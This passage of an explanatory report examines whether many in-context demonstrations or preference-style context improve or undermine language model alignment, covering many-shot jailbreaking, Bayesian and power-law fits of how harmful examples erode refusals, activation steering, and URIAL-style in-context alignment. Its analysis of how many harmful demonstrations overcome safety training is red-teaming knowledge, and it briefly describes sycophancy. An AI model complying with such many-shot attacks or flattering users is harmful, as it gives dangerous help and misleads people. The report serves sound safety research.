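# Do Many In-Context Examples or Preferences Help or Hurt a Language Model's Alignment?

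## What are many-shot examples and preference-style context?

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Each prediction depends on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training, and on the text so far. Developers shape behaviour mostly through the weights, by training the model to follow instructions and refuse requests for dangerous help. But the prompt also shapes behaviour, and any user can change it. A prompt may contain hundreds of worked examples, pairs of better and worse answers, or notes on what a user likes. Such material can bring a model closer to the values its developers and users intend, which is roughly what "alignment" means. Enough harmful examples, however, can override a model's refusals, and a preference stated early in a long conversation may have little effect by the end.

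### What a prompt contains

A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can use at once. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows*, almost everything counts towards this limit, including the conversation so far, descriptions of any tools the model can call, and the response it is writing. Current Claude models have a window of one million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input.

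Chat models treat this text differently depending on its role. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) describes the usual roles. The system role holds the system prompt, which normally comes from whoever deploys the model and which the model is trained to treat as authoritative. The user role holds what the person types, which may be anything, and the assistant role holds the model's own replies. When instructions conflict, developers need a rule for which one applies. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* places its rule, the Chain of Command, at the core of the company's guidance on model behaviour.

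A language model can pick up a task or behaviour from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. If a prompt lists several English words with their French translations, then one more English word, the model will usually translate that word too, without being told to. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, called this in-context learning. Each example is a demonstration, or shot, and usually consists of a request and an answer. In the paper's terms, a zero-shot prompt has only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt typically has 10 to 100. The paper deliberately left open whether the model learns something new from the examples or recognises a pattern from its training. Many-shot conditioning is the same procedure with dozens to thousands of demonstrations before the real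 request.

### Base models and further training

What demonstrations do depends on the training a model has already had. A base model has learned only to continue text from a very large collection of documents. Given a question, it may answer, or it may carry on with more questions, since lists of questions also occur in its training data. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further, usually by some mix of three methods:

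- In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates chosen answers.
- In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from preference pairs. Each pair is one request with two answers, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected, and training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

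Most companies publish little about this process. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. In *Olmo 3*, its researchers Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released a family of models along with the data and intermediate versions from every stage. Their Instruct models go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. For the version with 7 billion parameters (weights), *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports about 2.2 million SFT examples and about 260,000 preference pairs. Even a very long prompt holds only a tiny fraction of that. Such releases also let other researchers run the same prompt on the model from each stage and find the stage at which its response changed.

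Demonstrations may show a base model that a question calls for an answer. A model trained with SFT and DPO already has strong response tendencies, which demonstrations either reinforce or work against. Experiments on one kind of model are therefore weak evidence about the other.

### One value in five forms

Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and we want the model to value brevity. The prompt can convey that value in at least five ways.

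| Form | What the prompt contains besides the request |
|---|---|
| Instruction | A line in the system prompt: answer in one sentence. |
| Demonstration | A question about storing basil, followed by a one-sentence answer. |
| Preference pair | The basil question with two answers: one sentence, marked as preferred, and four paragraphs, marked as rejected. |
| Stated preference | A remark by the user, some messages earlier, that long answers are tiresome. |
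| User profile | A note that this person reads on a phone and has often asked for shorter replies. |

All five point to the same short answer about rice, but some require the model to infer more than others. The instruction states the value directly. The demonstration doesn't mention length, so a model might copy the basil answer's brevity, its food topic, its tone, or perhaps its opening verb. More demonstrations help the model identify brevity as the intended feature if they vary in everything except length.

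A preference pair narrows down the possible interpretations faster because it contrasts two answers to one question, but it is still ambiguous if the answers differ in more than one way. For example, if the long answer about basil is also wrong, the pair may show a preference for accuracy rather than brevity.

The remark about tiresome answers is nearly an instruction, but its scope is less clear. It may or may not apply to a later question that needs a long answer, and the model has to connect it with a request that does not mention it. With the profile, the model must also work out from facts about a person how to write for them. This report uses "preference-style context" to mean all prompt material that shows what someone prefers: preference pairs, stated preferences, profiles and past conversations. A plain demonstration, by contrast, shows an answer without indicating whose preference,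 if anyone's, it meets.

### Three things that studies call alignment

Researchers who write that examples in a prompt "align" or "misalign" a model may be measuring quite different things.

One sense of "alignment" is how well a model follows instructions. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in this sense. Its main measure is MT-Bench, in which another language model grades answers to open-ended questions and their follow-ups from 1 to 10. The score doesn't measure whether the model would help with a crime.

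Alignment can also mean refusing harmful requests, which researchers measure by sending a model such requests and counting how often it refuses. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026) uses this sense and distinguishes two kinds of example. In a benign compliance demonstration, the assistant helps with a harmless request, and in a harmful compliance demonstration, it helps with a harmful one. Because the assistant complies in both, it is an open question which kind will lead a model to stop refusing.

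Alignment can also mean fit to a particular person's preferences. No single answer about rice fits everyone best, since one reader wants a sentence and another wants the reasons. Fit can conflict with quality, because a user who likes agreement will be pleased by a model that endorses a bad plan. Endorsing the plan would be sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering someone when accuracy or good judgement calls for something else.

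A result on one of these need not hold for another, as an experiment by Ackerman and Panickssery shows. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open chat model from Meta, 48 demonstrations of compliance with harmful requests, followed by a new harmful request. Claude Sonnet 3.5, acting as judge, rated 56% of the model's responses appropriate. After they trained the model further on refusals in this situation, the figure rose to 98%. Its score on MT-Bench, which measures instruction following, went from 7.85 to 7.73, a difference well within the margin of error. The retraining did make the model somewhat worse at ordinary conversation. When the same judge compared the two models' replies to everyday chats side by side, it preferred the original model's reply in 53% of cases and the retrained model's in 22%.

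### Number of examples and length in tokens

Adding demonstrations to a prompt also makes it longer, and these two changes may have different effects. If each demonstration is about 250 tokens long, 512 of them fill 128,000 tokens. The same space could instead hold 128 demonstrations of 1,000 tokens each, or a single demonstration and a very long report on an unrelated topic.

Demonstration length varies nearly as much in real datasets. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) used a dataset of short questions to classify, with about 23 tokens per demonstration, and a dataset of conversations to summarise, with about 168. Two thousand demonstrations therefore take up about 45,000 tokens for the classification task and 336,000 for the summarisation task. It is hard to estimate a prompt's length in tokens from its number of examples, or the reverse,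 without knowing how long each example is.

Separating the effect of the examples from the effect of prompt length takes careful experimental design. Dai and Patel cut every demonstration to at most 2,000 characters so that harmful examples would not outweigh benign ones merely by being longer, but adding more examples still lengthens the prompt. Another approach is to lengthen the prompt and measure how the answers change, as *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) did on problem-solving tasks. Padding the prompt raised accuracy at first, but with further padding accuracy fell below that of a prompt with no demonstrations. The paper concludes that length alone can cause this drop. In contrast, when Bertsch and colleagues filled the window with relevant examples, accuracy rose or levelled off on nearly all of their datasets. Both results concern accuracy rather than safety, but they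 are reason enough to check what text was added in any long-prompt experiment. Dilution here means that an instruction, a preference or a warning sign loses influence because unrelated text has been added around it.

Many-shot prompting is recent because long context windows are recent. GPT-3 had a window of 2,048 tokens, enough for eight demonstrations of 250 tokens. As late as 2023, Li, Gong and colleagues wrote in *In-Context Learning with Many Demonstration Examples* that memory and computing requirements had left learning from many examples under-explored. Windows then grew quickly. Zhao and colleagues cite *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) and the work of Bertsch and colleagues as evidence that many examples clearly help in summarisation, translation and classification. Bertsch and colleagues tested a version of Meta's Llama 2 whose window had been extended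 from about 4,000 tokens to 80,000. Going from 10 demonstrations to 1,000 raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 percentage points across five classification datasets, and gains continued past 2,000 demonstrations. The 512 demonstrations that fill 128,000 tokens would now take up less than a seventh of GPT-6 Astra's input limit.

### Compliance rate and negative log-likelihood

Studies of refusal mostly report one of two measures. One is the compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers. Dai and Patel compute it as one minus the share of requests refused. They run each of 1,404 harmful requests with two random draws of demonstrations and use a classifier, WildGuard, to identify refusals. The measure is easy to understand but coarse, because a rambling, useless answer counts as compliance. A model that refused everything, including harmless requests, would also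 get a perfect score, so careful studies also test whether a model refuses too much.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures how improbable a given answer is under the model. A researcher chooses an answer in advance, such as a harmful one, and computes the probability *p* that the model assigns to it after a given prompt. The NLL is −ln *p*, so a lower value means a more probable answer. Because *p* is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, researchers often divide the NLL by the number of tokens to compare answers of different lengths.

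NLL can change when the compliance rate does not. Suppose some demonstrations raise the probability of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in a thousand. The answer's NLL falls from 13.8 to 6.9, but a researcher who samples a hundred responses before and after will most likely record a compliance rate of zero both times. The compliance rate is even less sensitive if the model always outputs its most probable next token, as it did when Ackerman and Panickssery generated their responses. The model then gives the same refusal until another continuation becomes more probable.

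Their figures are consistent with this. On one set of harmful questions, the judge found 95% of the original model's responses appropriate with no demonstrations, 96% with four, and 56% with 48. The NLL of the harmful answers fell along a regular curve as demonstrations were added, even between zero and four, where the judge's ratings barely changed.

That curve is roughly a power law. In its simplest form,

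NLL(*n*) = *C* · *n*^(−α),

where *n* is the number of shots. *C* is the starting level, known as the intercept, and α, the exponent, sets the speed of change as shots are added. Taking logarithms gives log NLL = log *C* − α log *n*, a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes. With made-up values of *C* = 2 and α = 0.25, the NLL is 2 at one shot, 1 at 16 and 0.5 at 256: each halving takes sixteen times as many examples. Some researchers, among them Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, fit a version with an added constant, so that the curve can level off above zero. A higher intercept means that a harmful answer starts out less probable, but as long as the exponent stays the same, more shots can make up the difference. Only a smaller exponent makes each further example count for less.

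NLL is also limited because it measures the likelihood of one particular answer, and a model may become more willing to help in very different words from the researcher's. A given NLL doesn't correspond to a fixed compliance rate either. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that harmful answers begin to appear at an NLL of around 1.0 per token on that set of questions, but they had to compare the curve with the model's actual responses to work this out.

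## Why does adding examples change a model's behaviour?

Demonstrations can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. The best-developed explanation is that the prompt serves as evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing. In Bayesian terms, training sets the prior, which is how probable each kind of text is before any evidence. The examples are the data, and the answer depends on the posterior, which is the updated probabilities after combining the two.

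*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives an early formal account. Training documents have a consistent structure. For instance, a page of short biographies repeats the same sequence of name, nationality and occupation. To predict such a page well, a model must infer its structure from the first few lines. When a prompt lists a few names with nationalities and ends on a new name, the same inference leads the model to give a nationality, even though no ordinary web page looks quite like that prompt.

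The paper proves that predictions become optimal as examples accumulate, if each example gives more information about the demonstrated structure than the odd format obscures. The proof also assumes that this structure was among those in training. The account therefore explains how a prompt can bring out a behaviour the model already has, but does not cover new behaviours.

### The Bayesian scaling law

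Arora and colleagues turned this idea into a formula for how a behaviour becomes more probable as examples accumulate. In the simplest case there are two candidates: the behaviour that the examples show and the model's default. After *n* examples, the probability of the next demonstrated answer is

*p*(*n*) = [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(K*n*+1) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(K*n*+1)] / [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(K*n*) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(K*n*)]

The symbols have these meanings:

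- ρ⁺ is the prior probability of the demonstrated behaviour, and ρ⁻ is the prior probability of the default. With two candidates they sum to 1.
- P⁺ is the probability of a demonstrated answer under the demonstrated behaviour. P⁻ is the probability of that same answer under the default.
- K is the efficiency coefficient. At K = 1 each example counts as one full Bayesian update, and at K = 0.1 it takes ten examples to make one.

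The formula looks worse than it is. It is an average of P⁺ and P⁻, weighted by how probable each behaviour has become, and those weights are easier to follow as odds:

posterior odds = (ρ⁺/ρ⁻) × (P⁺/P⁻)^(K*n*)

Suppose an unwanted behaviour has a prior probability of 0.001 after training, each example is three times as likely under that behaviour as under the default, and K is 1. The odds of the unwanted behaviour start at 1 to 999 and triple with every example. They become even when 3^*n* = 999, so *n* = ln 999 / ln 3, or about 6.3 examples.

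Suppose the developer trains further and cuts the prior a thousandfold, to 0.000001. The behaviour then reaches even odds after about 12.6 examples, so about six more examples offset the extra training. With an efficiency coefficient of 0.1, the number of examples needed is ten times larger, about 63 before the extra training and 126 after it.

| Examples | Posterior from a prior of 0.001 | From a prior of 0.000001 | From a prior of 0.9 |
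|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 90% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.003% | 99.6% |
| 6 | 42% | 0.07% | 99.98% |
| 9 | 95% | 1.9% | over 99.99% |
| 12 | 99.8% | 35% | over 99.99% |
| 15 | 99.99% | 93% | over 99.99% |

The last column shows a behaviour that the developer wants and that training has already made usual. The first good example raises the behaviour's probability from 90% to 96.4% and the second raises it to 98.8%, so all later examples together can add only just over one percentage point. If P⁺ is 0.6 and P⁻ is 0.2, the probability of the wanted answer is 0.56 with no examples and 0.59 with one, and it can never exceed 0.60. With the same two values, examples of the unwanted behaviour would raise the probability of that behaviour's answers from 0.20 to nearly 0.60. Under this law, examples have the most effect where training has left a behaviour improbable, and good examples can do little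 to help a model that is already well trained.

Additional good examples still keep tripling the odds of good behaviour even when the percentages barely change, so it would take more contrary examples to reverse the effect later. Examples of good behaviour also usually show something narrower, such as a house style or an unusual format, and they can change the model's behaviour a lot if that narrower feature has a low prior.

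The first two columns also show why giving bad behaviour a small prior isn't the same as removing it. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) describe a model as a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component, whose weights shift with the prompt. They proved that if the ill-behaved component has any weight above zero, and its text is distinguishable enough from the rest, some prompt will bring the model's behaviour as close to that component's as one likes. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, the same holds when the developer puts an aligning instruction first, because the instruction gives only finite protection. The proof shows only that such a prompt exists. It may be longer than the context window, or the developer may filter it out.

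### The power law and what training buys

The main rival to the Bayesian law is a power law. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, fitted it to harmful examples and found the same form on harmless tasks:

NLL(*n*) = C · *n*^(−α) + K

C and α are again the intercept and exponent. K is a floor that the NLL approaches as examples accumulate. It is unrelated to the efficiency coefficient, although both papers use the same letter.

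The two laws give different answers about how much protection a developer gets by making a behaviour less probable at the start. Solving the power law for the number of examples that brings the NLL down to some target *t* gives

*n* = (C / (*t* − K))^(1/α)

Multiplying C by some factor *r* therefore multiplies the number of examples needed by *r*^(1/α). If C = 2 and α = 0.25, as before, and the floor is zero, reaching an NLL of 0.5 takes 256 examples. If C = 4, it takes 4,096, or sixteen times as many.

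In the Bayesian law, dividing the prior odds of an unwanted behaviour by *r* increases the number of examples needed to produce it by ln *r* / (K ln(P⁺/P⁻)). If K = 0.1 and each example is three times as likely under the unwanted behaviour, cutting the prior odds by a factor of 1,000 adds about 63 examples, whether the behaviour previously needed 60 or 600.

A thousandfold cut in the prior and a doubling of C are not equal amounts of training, so the two results don't compare directly, but they have different practical consequences. At 250 tokens per example, the 63 extra examples under the Bayesian law take up about 16,000 tokens, a tiny part of a current context window. The 4,096 examples under the power law would need about a million tokens, more than GPT-6 Astra accepts as input. If the power law holds, ordinary safety training might therefore make a dangerous prompt too long for any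 user to send, at least until context windows grow again. Achieving the same under the Bayesian law would take an extremely small prior.

Under either law, training that made a model respond more slowly to each example would help more than training that only lowered the starting probability. Halving the efficiency coefficient doubles the number of examples needed. In the power law, lowering α from 0.25 to 0.2 raises the number needed from 256 to 1,024.

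### Tests on synthetic data

Nobody knows the true prior of a real model, so Arora and colleagues began with models whose prior they knew. They used GINC, a type of artificial data that Xie and colleagues had devised. Its documents come from hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between unseen states and emit a symbol at each step. Arora and colleagues drew documents in equal shares from five such processes and trained small models on them from scratch, using the GPT-2 architecture with 1 to 16 layers. Models with at least three layers learned from examples in the prompt.

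The fitted law correctly recovered roughly equal priors for the five processes. The efficiency coefficient also rose, as it should, when each example was longer and so more informative. These checks are more useful than a good fit alone because they show that the parameters can mean what their names suggest.

The researchers then trained the models further to favour one process over the other four. Small amounts of SFT changed the fitted prior a great deal but changed the models' knowledge of the disfavoured processes much less. The prior shifted abruptly once the amount of SFT passed a threshold, which was higher for larger models. With enough SFT, the knowledge declined too. DPO lowered the fitted probabilities for all five processes, including the favoured one, and every law fitted worse as DPO continued. The idea that further training only reweights existing behaviours therefore describes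 light SFT fairly well, but it is a poor description of heavy DPO.

These tests compared four laws: the Bayesian law, the power law, a "bounded" power law and a logistic function. The last two are curves that level off at both ends. The table gives each law's average error as a fraction of the average probability it was meant to predict, so 0.03 is an error of about 3%.

| Law | Synthetic data, fitted to the whole curve | Synthetic data, predicted from the first 5% | Real models, fitted to the whole curve |
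|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |

The Bayesian law is clearly more accurate only in the middle column, which tests predictions of the rest of a curve from its first twentieth. Such predictions are useful because they forecast many-shot behaviour from few-shot behaviour. But when the predictions were based on the first tenth of the curve instead, the ordinary power law was slightly more accurate on average.

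### Tests on real models

Arora and colleagues tested seven real instruction-tuned models from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They used two reasoning benchmarks, three personality questionnaires (on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy) and a set of harmful requests based on the benchmark HarmBench. For each model and dataset, they built 50 prompts that filled a context window of 4,000 to about 8,000 tokens, and discarded the last tenth because many models deteriorated near the end.

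The last column of the table shows that the four laws are very close, and most of the differences are not statistically significant. This is the main weakness of the Bayesian case. Two laws can give almost identical predictions over the range that anyone has measured but different predictions at thousands of examples, so a good fit to the measured range doesn't show which law to trust beyond it.

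The Bayesian law was also less accurate on the harmful requests than on average. For Llama 3.1 8B, its error was about 2% on the personality questionnaires but 19% on the harmful requests. For Gemma 2B, its error on the harmful requests was over 100%, so the typical error was larger than the quantity being predicted. The rival laws did no better on these requests. The measure was also limited to the probability of a fixed compliant opening phrase, and a model that begins with such a phrase may still refuse a sentence later.

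The comparison most relevant to alignment is between the base Llama 3.1 8B model and its chat version, Instruct. Instruct had a lower fitted prior on unsafe behaviour, but the posterior of both versions saturated as examples accumulated, so tuning had delayed the unsafe behaviour without preventing it. Arora and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning changes only the prior over behaviours and leaves the model's knowledge of them intact.

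"Merely" is too strong for their own fitted values. If only the prior had changed, the other parameters should have stayed about the same, and they didn't:

| Fitted efficiency coefficient | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 |
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 |

On the questionnaires, each example carried two to four times less weight in the tuned model. On the harmful requests, each example carried more than twice as much weight, while the fitted P⁺ fell from 0.85 to 0.39. These shifts are hard to interpret because the pace of learning depends on both K and the ratio of P⁺ to P⁻, and a fitting procedure can offset a change in one with a change in the other. The shifts do suggest that tuning changed more than the starting point. The simpler finding, that enough examples still brought out the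 suppressed behaviour, does not depend on how the shifts are interpreted.

The derivation also assumes, for simplicity, that all the examples in a prompt are identical, so each multiplies the odds by the same factor. Real examples vary in length and clarity, and the tenth example of a pattern may add little to the first nine. The efficiency coefficient partly accounts for this by discounting every example equally, but it cannot represent a discount that grows with each successive example.

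### Whether every example counts equally

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, built in such a growing discount. In their model the logarithm of the odds after *N* examples is

log odds = *b* + γ · *N*^(1−α)

Here *b* is the log of the prior odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α sets how quickly further examples lose value. At α = 0, every example counts the same and the formula reduces to the Bayesian rule above. When α is between 0 and 1, evidence still accumulates, but more and more slowly. This discount doesn't follow from Bayes' rule. The researchers derived it by assuming that the NLL of each successive example falls as a power law, because earlier experiments had found this pattern.

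Setting the log odds to zero gives the crossover point, where the demonstrated behaviour becomes as probable as its opposite:

*N*\* = (−*b*/γ)^(1/(1−α))

This puts their model between the two laws on the value of training. With the worked example's threefold evidence (γ = ln 3) and α = 0.5, a prior of 0.001 needs about 40 examples instead of 6.3. Lowering the prior a thousandfold raises that to about 158, and lowering it another thousandfold raises it to about 356. Each cut adds more examples than the one before, but far fewer than if every cut multiplied the number of examples by the same factor.

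The experiments used yes/no questions about traits and views that training usually suppresses, such as psychopathy or the belief that life has no meaning, with up to 128 examples in the prompt. The researchers also steered the model, which means adding a fixed vector to its internal activations as it runs. They computed this vector from the difference between the activations for "yes" and "no" answers. In their account, steering changes the prior and examples supply evidence, so the two effects should add in the log odds.

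Within a moderate range of steering strengths, steering a model towards a trait shifted the whole learning curve so that the model needed fewer examples to show it, and steering away had the opposite effect. For Llama 3.1 8B, the equation's predictions for steering strengths not used in the fit correlated at 0.98 with the actual probabilities, and predicted crossover points correlated at 0.97 with the observed ones. Results for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B were similar, though the correlation for Qwen's crossover points was somewhat lower, at 0.91. This is better evidence for the equation than another close fit to a single curve, because the researchers changed one term and the behaviour changed roughly as the equation predicted.

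For traits that models already tend to express, such as an interest in science, some curves rose more sharply or levelled off sooner. The correlation for these traits was lower, at 0.87, but the pattern is consistent with the wanted behaviour in the worked example. Llama 3.1 70B, the only larger model studied, took on the suppressed traits after only a few examples, so crossover points from small models are a poor guide to larger ones. The equation also describes averages over many prompts and a choice between two answers, whereas a refusal or a piece of advice has far more than two alternatives.

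### Whether in-context learning is Bayesian at all

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) conclude that it is not. They test for the martingale property, which Bayesian predictions must satisfy. For example, a Bayesian forecaster who has seen fifty flips of a biased coin might generate more flips from their own predictions. These flips contain no new information about the coin, so on average they should leave the forecast unchanged. If the forecast drifts, the forecaster isn't following Bayes' rule.

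The researchers ran this test on models including Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After seeing 50 real coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, and GPT-4 was the main exception. Failures were more frequent when the models generated 100. With numbers from a bell curve instead of coin flips, most models drifted clearly even over short stretches. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a version written in words, about patients with a symptom and a disease. In a separate check, the uncertainty of Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly with added data than a Bayesian's would.

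In another coin-flip experiment, *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models often start with a biased prior but then update on the flips in their prompt broadly as Bayes' rule requires. The flips also outweighed an explicit statement of the coin's bias. This is compatible with Falck and colleagues' result, because they studied what happens when a model's own output becomes its evidence, whereas many-shot prompts consist of examples that someone else supplied. The drift may matter more in long conversations, where the model wrote much of the context itself.

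The strict claim that language models perform Bayesian inference is false for the models in that test. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) also found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on a prompt, although they do far better when they can reason at length and run code. To answer the alignment question, we need only a weaker claim, that a behaviour's starting probability and the examples for it combine roughly additively on the log-odds scale. The steering experiments directly support this claim, at least for yes/no questions.

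In the same scheme, instructions act as information about the prior. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) measures how many examples a task description is worth in an artificial problem, where the task is to predict numbers from a rule with five unknown coefficients. For an ideal Bayesian, a precise description that certainly applies is worth about 106 examples. If there is a one in ten chance that the description belongs to a different task, it is worth only 4.7 examples before the Bayesian has seen any. After 100 examples, its value rises back to 83.5, because the examples have shown whether the description applies.

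Language models that answered without reasoning relied much less on highly specific descriptions than the ideal predictor did, and most came close to it only when they could reason first. Although a regression problem is very different from a system prompt about safety, the calculation gives a reason to expect that examples and instructions will interact. Examples that agree with an instruction can increase its influence, and examples that contradict it are evidence that it does not apply.

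## Do more good examples make a model better aligned?

Good examples should help most when a model's training has left it unlikely to behave well, as is the case with a base model. In-context alignment means trying to make a base model act as an assistant without further training, by putting a short instruction and a few well-written answers in the prompt before the user's request. This is much cheaper than training, but it may not work as well, and a hundred examples may not work better than three.

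### Three examples instead of training

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version, URIAL, short for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment." An earlier project, LIMA, had turned a base model into a good assistant with only 1,000 training examples. LIMA proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that base models already have nearly all the knowledge they need and that further training mostly teaches them how to present it.

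To test it, Lin and colleagues took answers from the chat version of Llama 2 and checked what the base model would have written at each token. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three choices 92.2% of the time. Many of the tokens that differed set the tone of an answer, such as "Thank" or "However", or were part of refusals and warnings.

The URIAL prompt therefore concentrates on style. It has an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, followed by three requests with answers. A typical answer has a friendly opening, a numbered list and a short summary. One request is for help in hurting a friend who stole money, and the answer to it is a refusal that suggests better ways to deal with the problem. The whole prompt is 1,011 tokens long.

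Lin and colleagues tested URIAL on 800 ordinary requests and 200 harmful ones. OpenAI models scored the answers from 1 to 5, for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement on the ordinary requests and for safety on the harmful ones. Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 without examples, 3.18 with examples whose answers were unstyled, and 4.33 with URIAL, close to the 4.47 of its chat version. Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, above the 4.44 of its official chat version.

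The paper recommends three examples over eight, but its evidence for this is mixed:

| Model and number of examples | Helpfulness | Depth | Safety | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 3 examples | 4.22 | 3.88 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Llama-2-7B, 8 examples | 4.08 | 3.68 | 4.97 | 4.37 |
| Mistral-7B, 3 examples | 4.57 | 4.18 | 4.92 | 4.63 |
| Mistral-7B, 8 examples | 4.52 | 4.05 | 5.00 | 4.62 |

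On Llama-2-7B, using eight examples instead of three made the model much safer and slightly worse at everything else. The five added examples covered maths, coding, poetry, a practical procedure and safety, so the safety improvement may come from the second safety example and have little to do with the number of examples. Three examples also take less compute, which was part of the reason for recommending them.

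### Up to 250 examples

Zhao and colleagues used MT-Bench to test URIAL on more base models. In all nine comparisons, the base model with URIAL had a lower average score than the official chat version. The gap was tiny for Llama-2-70B (7.11 against 7.20), which Lin and colleagues had also used, but large for the newer Llama-3-70B (6.40 against 8.74) and for GPT-4 (6.50 against 8.99). The finding that three examples can match full training is therefore an old result about weaker chat models, and it already did not hold up in 2024.

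They then added many more examples, drawn at random from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 high-quality requests and answers that a GPT-4 model had generated. Mistral-7B-v0.2 had room for about 50 and Llama-3.1-8B for 250. Scores on the first question of each MT-Bench conversation rose until there were 20 to 30 examples and then levelled off. For Llama, they even declined slightly beyond 100. Results were similar on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to one from GPT-4-Turbo, with a correction for length:

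| Examples | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 12.0% | 8.7% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 11.6% |
| 10 | 14.9% | 15.1% |
| 20 | 13.2% | 15.2% |
| 30 | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| 50 | 13.8% | 15.5% |

A single example gave Mistral about three quarters of its largest gain, and ten examples gave Llama nearly all of its largest gain. In classification, by contrast, Bertsch and colleagues found gains beyond 2,000 demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a model can infer the style of the answers from its prompt, but that the examples are too weak a signal for it to learn much more from many of them.

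The examples do convey more than style, though. When the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B six examples and moved each answer to the next question, the score fell from 7.81 to 2.13, far below the 6.25 it scored with no examples. Presumably the model followed the pattern in its prompt and answered some other question. When the examples contained only answers, the model scored 6.98.

Choosing examples carefully worked better than adding random ones, but only the first chosen example helped much. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates as a fourth example after URIAL's three, kept the best, and repeated the search for a fifth and a sixth. The fourth example raised Llama's first-question score from 6.95 to 7.61, matching the score reached with dozens of random examples. The fifth and sixth added only 0.20 in total, and they slightly lowered Mistral's score. Even the first gain may be partly an artefact,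 since the search used the same 80 MT-Bench questions as the final test. On AlpacaEval, the chosen fourth example helped Llama but made Mistral slightly worse.

The clearest failure was on follow-up questions, where adding more examples made the second answer in a conversation worse, until it scored below the base model with no examples. All these examples were single exchanges, so nothing in the prompt showed how to continue a conversation. Adding a follow-up to each of URIAL's three examples raised Llama's second-answer score from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding three more two-part examples, set apart by a label, raised it to 6.71, but adding six instead of three lowered it to 6.33. Llama's official chat version scored 7.73.

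### The same examples as training data

Zhao and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, between prompting a model with examples and training it on the same examples with supervised fine-tuning. For Mistral, the two methods gave almost the same first-question scores up to 50 examples, after which only fine-tuning kept improving. For Llama, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best prompt.

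A developer who has 20 good examples but can't afford training therefore loses little by putting the examples in the prompt, as long as users ask only one question. On follow-up questions, fine-tuning was clearly better and improved with more data, even though its training examples were also single exchanges. Training seems to have taught the model something more general about being an assistant, while the prompt taught it to produce answers like the ones shown.

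Results on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 requests with instructions that a program can check, also support this. In *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024), Llama-2-7B satisfied 26.5% of the requests with no added prompt, 20.6% with URIAL and 41.5% in its chat version. URIAL made almost no difference for the 70B model (30.9% without it and 31.1% with it). So answers that a judge rates as more helpful and engaging are no more likely to follow a precise instruction, and in small models they may be less likely to.

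### What one sentence did for safety

Huang and colleagues also divided the URIAL prompt into its format (the labels that mark requests and answers), its system prompt and its examples, and tested every combination on three sizes of Llama 2. GPT-4o judged the responses to 100 ordinary and 100 harmful requests. The examples mattered most by far. The 70B model averaged 3.81 with the format and system prompt but no examples, while the 7B model averaged at least 4.19 in every version that included examples.

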